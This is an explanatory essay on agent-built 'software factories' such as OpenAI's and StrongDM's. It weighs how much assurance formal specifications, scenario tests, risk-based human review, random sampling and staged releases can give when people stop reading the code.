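An OpenAI team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the repository held about a million lines, all written by agents, including the tests and the CI configuration. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work. They may review pull requests but don't have to. The coding agent revises each change until the review agents approve it, and often merges the change itself.

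People still choose the priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. Programs enforce rules about the code's structure, such as which parts may depend on which others. These rules keep the code consistent but can't show whether a feature does what users want. Evidence of that comes from agents, which operate the running application in a browser, and from the hundreds of OpenAI employees who use the product.

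Few checks can block a merge on Lopopolo's team, and when a test fails only some of the time, the team often runs it again. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce so much, and that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower team. The consequences of a failure seem at least as important as the team's speed. An internal product can be broken for an hour without much harm, but a payment system might charge thousands of customers twice in the hour it takes agents to fix it.

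Lopopolo gives no defect rate. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but now agents regularly search for it and propose fixes. He says the team doesn't know whether the program's structure will stay coherent over several years.

StrongDM, which sells security software, has a stricter policy. Its staff must neither write nor review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), which calls this arrangement a software factory. *「ソフトウェアファクトリー」とは結局何か* (一色, 2026) explains that a software factory that releases code after automated checks alone is usually called a "dark factory", after factories that need no lights because nobody works in them.

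StrongDM checks its software against a collection of scenarios, each describing something a user does from start to finish. The company often stores these scenarios outside the codebase, and a language model can judge whether the software satisfies them, according to a StrongDM passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The agents also test the software against replicas of outside services, including Okta for sign-in and Slack for messaging, according to StrongDM's blog.

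The scenarios therefore work much like hidden tests, but the replicas could introduce errors. If the agent that builds the Okta replica misunderstands when a login expires, the replica may accept an old login that the real service would refuse. The product would then pass a test it should have failed.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the replicas, so it is hard to trace a fault to someone who looked at the work. This slightly understates the human role, because StrongDM says that people define the scenarios and constraints, and so decide what the software should do. But models judge whether it does that, which is a lot to rely on them for in a product that protects other companies' systems.

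### Proving a property of a bank transfer

A team can get stronger evidence than a model's judgment by writing a *formal specification*, which states in mathematical notation what data a system holds and how each operation may change it. An *invariant* is a condition that every operation must preserve.

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, tried this with transfers in an online bank. ChatGPT drafted the proofs and wrote the programs, and he didn't read the code line by line. Let *B*(*a*) be the balance of account *a*. If account *s* holds at least the amount *f*, a transfer from *s* to *t* changes two balances:

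*B*′(*s*) = *B*(*s*) − *f*

*B*′(*t*) = *B*(*t*) + *f*

If *s* holds less than *f*, nothing changes. The invariant is that the sum of all balances stays the same. It holds because −*f* and +*f* cancel out in the new sum and the other accounts haven't changed.

Suppose account A starts with 100 dollars and account B with 40:

| Event | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| A's owner sends 30 to B | 70 | 70 | 140 |
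| A's owner tries to send 130, and the bank refuses | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| The bank forgets to check the balance and sends the 130 | −30 | 170 | 140 |
| B's owner takes 30 from A without permission | 70 | 70 | 140 |

Each row after the first begins from the starting balances. The proof covers any number of accounts and any sequence of transfers in the specification, but nobody proved that the program follows the specification.

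Farchi's evidence about the program comes from running it. The program simulated random transfers among six accounts and compared the total balance before and after. The totals matched in every run. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but essentially the same proof still applied to the specification.

He also recognised that an invariant may hold in a simulation only because nothing happened that could break it. ChatGPT therefore proposed five conditions for a thorough simulation. For example, some transfers had to succeed and others fail, and at least one scheduled transfer had to wait and then go through. ChatGPT's own program reported that the simulation met all five.

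Farchi explicitly notes the gap between specification and program. Tools such as Dafny can close it by checking mathematically that the code itself satisfies a formal specification. This takes more work, but a team would no longer have to infer from a few simulated runs that the program follows the specification.

### What the proof doesn't cover

The last two rows of the table satisfy the invariant, but no bank would accept them. Farchi deliberately removed the balance check from one version of the specification, and the proof still succeeded, although ChatGPT pointed out the missing rule. In another version, ChatGPT left out the rule that the sender must own the account the money comes from. Farchi noticed this when he reviewed the specification, but the proof couldn't have exposed it, because the invariant still holds when stolen money stays in the bank.

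That is essentially the same error as the missing ownership check in the online shop's download feature. A proof can rule it out only if someone thinks to state ownership as a requirement. Proving conservation would not help with the fee console either, because two 60-dollar reversals without a supervisor also leave the bank's total unchanged.

People can also misstate a requirement in mathematical notation. One condition that Farchi counts among ChatGPT's successes requires any two accounts with the same owner to be the same account. This would forbid anyone from having two accounts, yet every user in his simulation has two.

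The conservation proof also relies on the unstated assumption that money moves between two different accounts. If a customer sends 30 dollars from an account holding 100 dollars to that same account, the formulas give it two new balances, 70 and 130. A program that calculates both before saving either would keep whichever it saves last, and the total would be wrong. Farchi's simulation picked accounts at random, so it may well have included such transfers and handled them correctly, but none of the five conditions requires one. A proof checker would probably have exposed this gap, because the cancellation fails when the accounts are the same, but it would not have flagged the missing ownership rule.

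### Choosing what a person still reads

Since each of these oracles can miss something important, a team has to decide where human attention would help most. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the OpenAI report, recommends directing human input there instead of trying to eliminate it. Osmani thinks the decision to stop reading code depends on how much effort it takes to check work that nobody read and to undo a failure that the checks missed.

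A team can apply this by sorting changes according to how much harm they could do and how easily it could reverse that harm. For the online shop, the result might be:

| Change | Worst likely result | Can the team undo it? | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | Confused customers | Yes | Nothing, unless it falls in a random sample |
| Let customers download their orders | Leaked purchase histories | No | The code that controls access, and its tests |
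| Delete orders older than ten years | Loss of records the shop still needs | Only from a backup | The whole diff, before it runs |
| Reorganise 80 files | New faults in many features | Usually | The plan and selected files, or several smaller changes |

A change's size also affects its risk, but a small change isn't necessarily safe, since the download feature's worst error is a single missing line. The agent that wrote a change shouldn't be the only one to rate its risk, because it can't report a danger it hasn't noticed. A program can at least flag every change that touches customer records.

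Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* describes a low-risk case. An engineer asked an agent to remove an unsuccessful experiment, glanced at the diff, approved it and let it merge automatically. This took five minutes and cost $1.32. The engineer expected at worst a few leftover references to the experiment and trusted CI to catch any bugs. A quick glance was reasonable because the team could restore the deleted code. But losing a useful test would look normal in a change that deletes code, so the reviewer should at least check the list of deleted tests.

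Abnormal, a security company, requires a person to approve every change to its live product. Its *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* says its factory, Nora, has merged more than 360 pull requests since late April 2026. One of them was a fix to two files, which an engineer marked ready for review at 12:38 and approved at 12:40. A second engineer approved it about an hour later. Two minutes may be enough to review a fix that small, especially for someone who has read the plan.

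The Japanese software company freee aims for what it calls a "Selective Dark Factory", in which people choose the points that need human judgment. According to 一色, the company says its factory works best where specs and business rules are already written down.

### What a 10% sample can catch

A team should also read a random sample of the other changes, in case its list of risks is incomplete. Suppose five of a month's 200 changes are defective, and a reviewer reads 10% of the 200. She has a 90% chance of skipping any one defective change and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of skipping all five, so she has a 41% chance of reading at least one.

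She may also overlook the defect in a change she opens. The table assumes that she notices half of the defects in front of her:

| Share of changes read | Chance of opening at least one defective change | Chance of noticing at least one defect | Average number noticed, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 67% | 41% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 97% | 76% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 100% | 97% | 2.5 |

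With a 10% sample, 95% of the defects reach users unless another check stops them. The team could instead read every change that affects payments or permissions. If 30 of the 200 changes do, and these include three of the five defective ones, the team will read all three. A random sample of 30 would include fewer than one defective change on average.

Random samples are more useful for measuring how well the other checks work. Even with a 10% sample, the reviewer has a 79% chance of noticing at least one defect over six months if the defect rate stays the same. She can then investigate why the other checks missed it and add a test or a rule.

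In *Designing Software for Software Factories*, Shrivu wants every review to improve the factory in this way, so that it needs less review over time. A team that follows this advice should keep sampling after it drops regular reviews. Otherwise it won't know whether the defects have stopped or people have just stopped reporting them.

### Releasing to a few users first

Some defects will get through no matter what the team reads. Osmani cites an analysis in which Anthropic estimated that automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

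In a *staged release*, the team gives the new version to a few users first and watches for problems before giving it to everyone else. If something goes wrong, the team can *roll back* by restoring the previous version. Similarly, Sumner merged the Rust port before he was confident enough to release it, and Bun first offered the new version as an opt-in preview.

In June 2026, Claude Code also began to use the Rust version, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding Rust file names in his copy of Claude Code, and he estimates that the new version is running on millions of devices. He also notes that it still wasn't Bun's stable release by mid-July. Claude Code's many users were therefore testing the version before its stable release, most of them probably without knowing it.

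A staged release works well for catching crashes and slow pages, which show up quickly in the logs. It would do little to catch the faulty order download. The first thousand customers would download their own orders, the logs would look normal, and the team would expand the release. If someone later discovered that the link also worked for other people's orders, rolling back would stop further leaks but wouldn't recover the data already leaked. Rolling back can also fail if the new version has saved data in a form that the old one can't read.

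### The comparison with compilers

Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their source code, so one could argue that they needn't read an agent's code either. Farchi's method suggests this comparison because he treats the specification as the thing to maintain and the code as output that an agent can regenerate.

Osmani argues that nobody can certify an agent as engineers once certified code generators, since its output may change from one run to the next. This is a problem for testing, since earlier test results no longer apply once a team regenerates its program. But even an agent that always produced the same code from the same spec would differ from a compiler in a more important way.

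A compiler translates a precise language by fixed rules. When a programmer writes `amount > 100`, the language defines what happens at exactly 100, and every correct compiler must respect that. If a bank writes "reversals above 100 dollars" in a spec, the agent has to decide whether two reversals of 60 dollars count together. Even a perfectly repeatable agent could make the wrong choice every time. The programmer doesn't need to read the compiler's output because she has already made the decisions that matter to her, while an engineer who delegates from a spec has made only some of them.

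Compilers have bugs too, but many programmers use the same compiler on many programs, so they tend to find the common bugs, and each fix helps all of them. A program written by an agent may have no users except the team's own customers.

The comparison works better when the agent has less to decide. In the Bun port, the old program and its tests settled nearly every question about what the new one should do, but agents still introduced at least 19 regressions while translating from one precise language to another. Because the translation had no fixed rules, Sumner needed the test suite to find the mistakes. A team that asks an agent to build a new feature from two pages of English leaves it many more decisions, and usually has far fewer tests to reveal the wrong ones.
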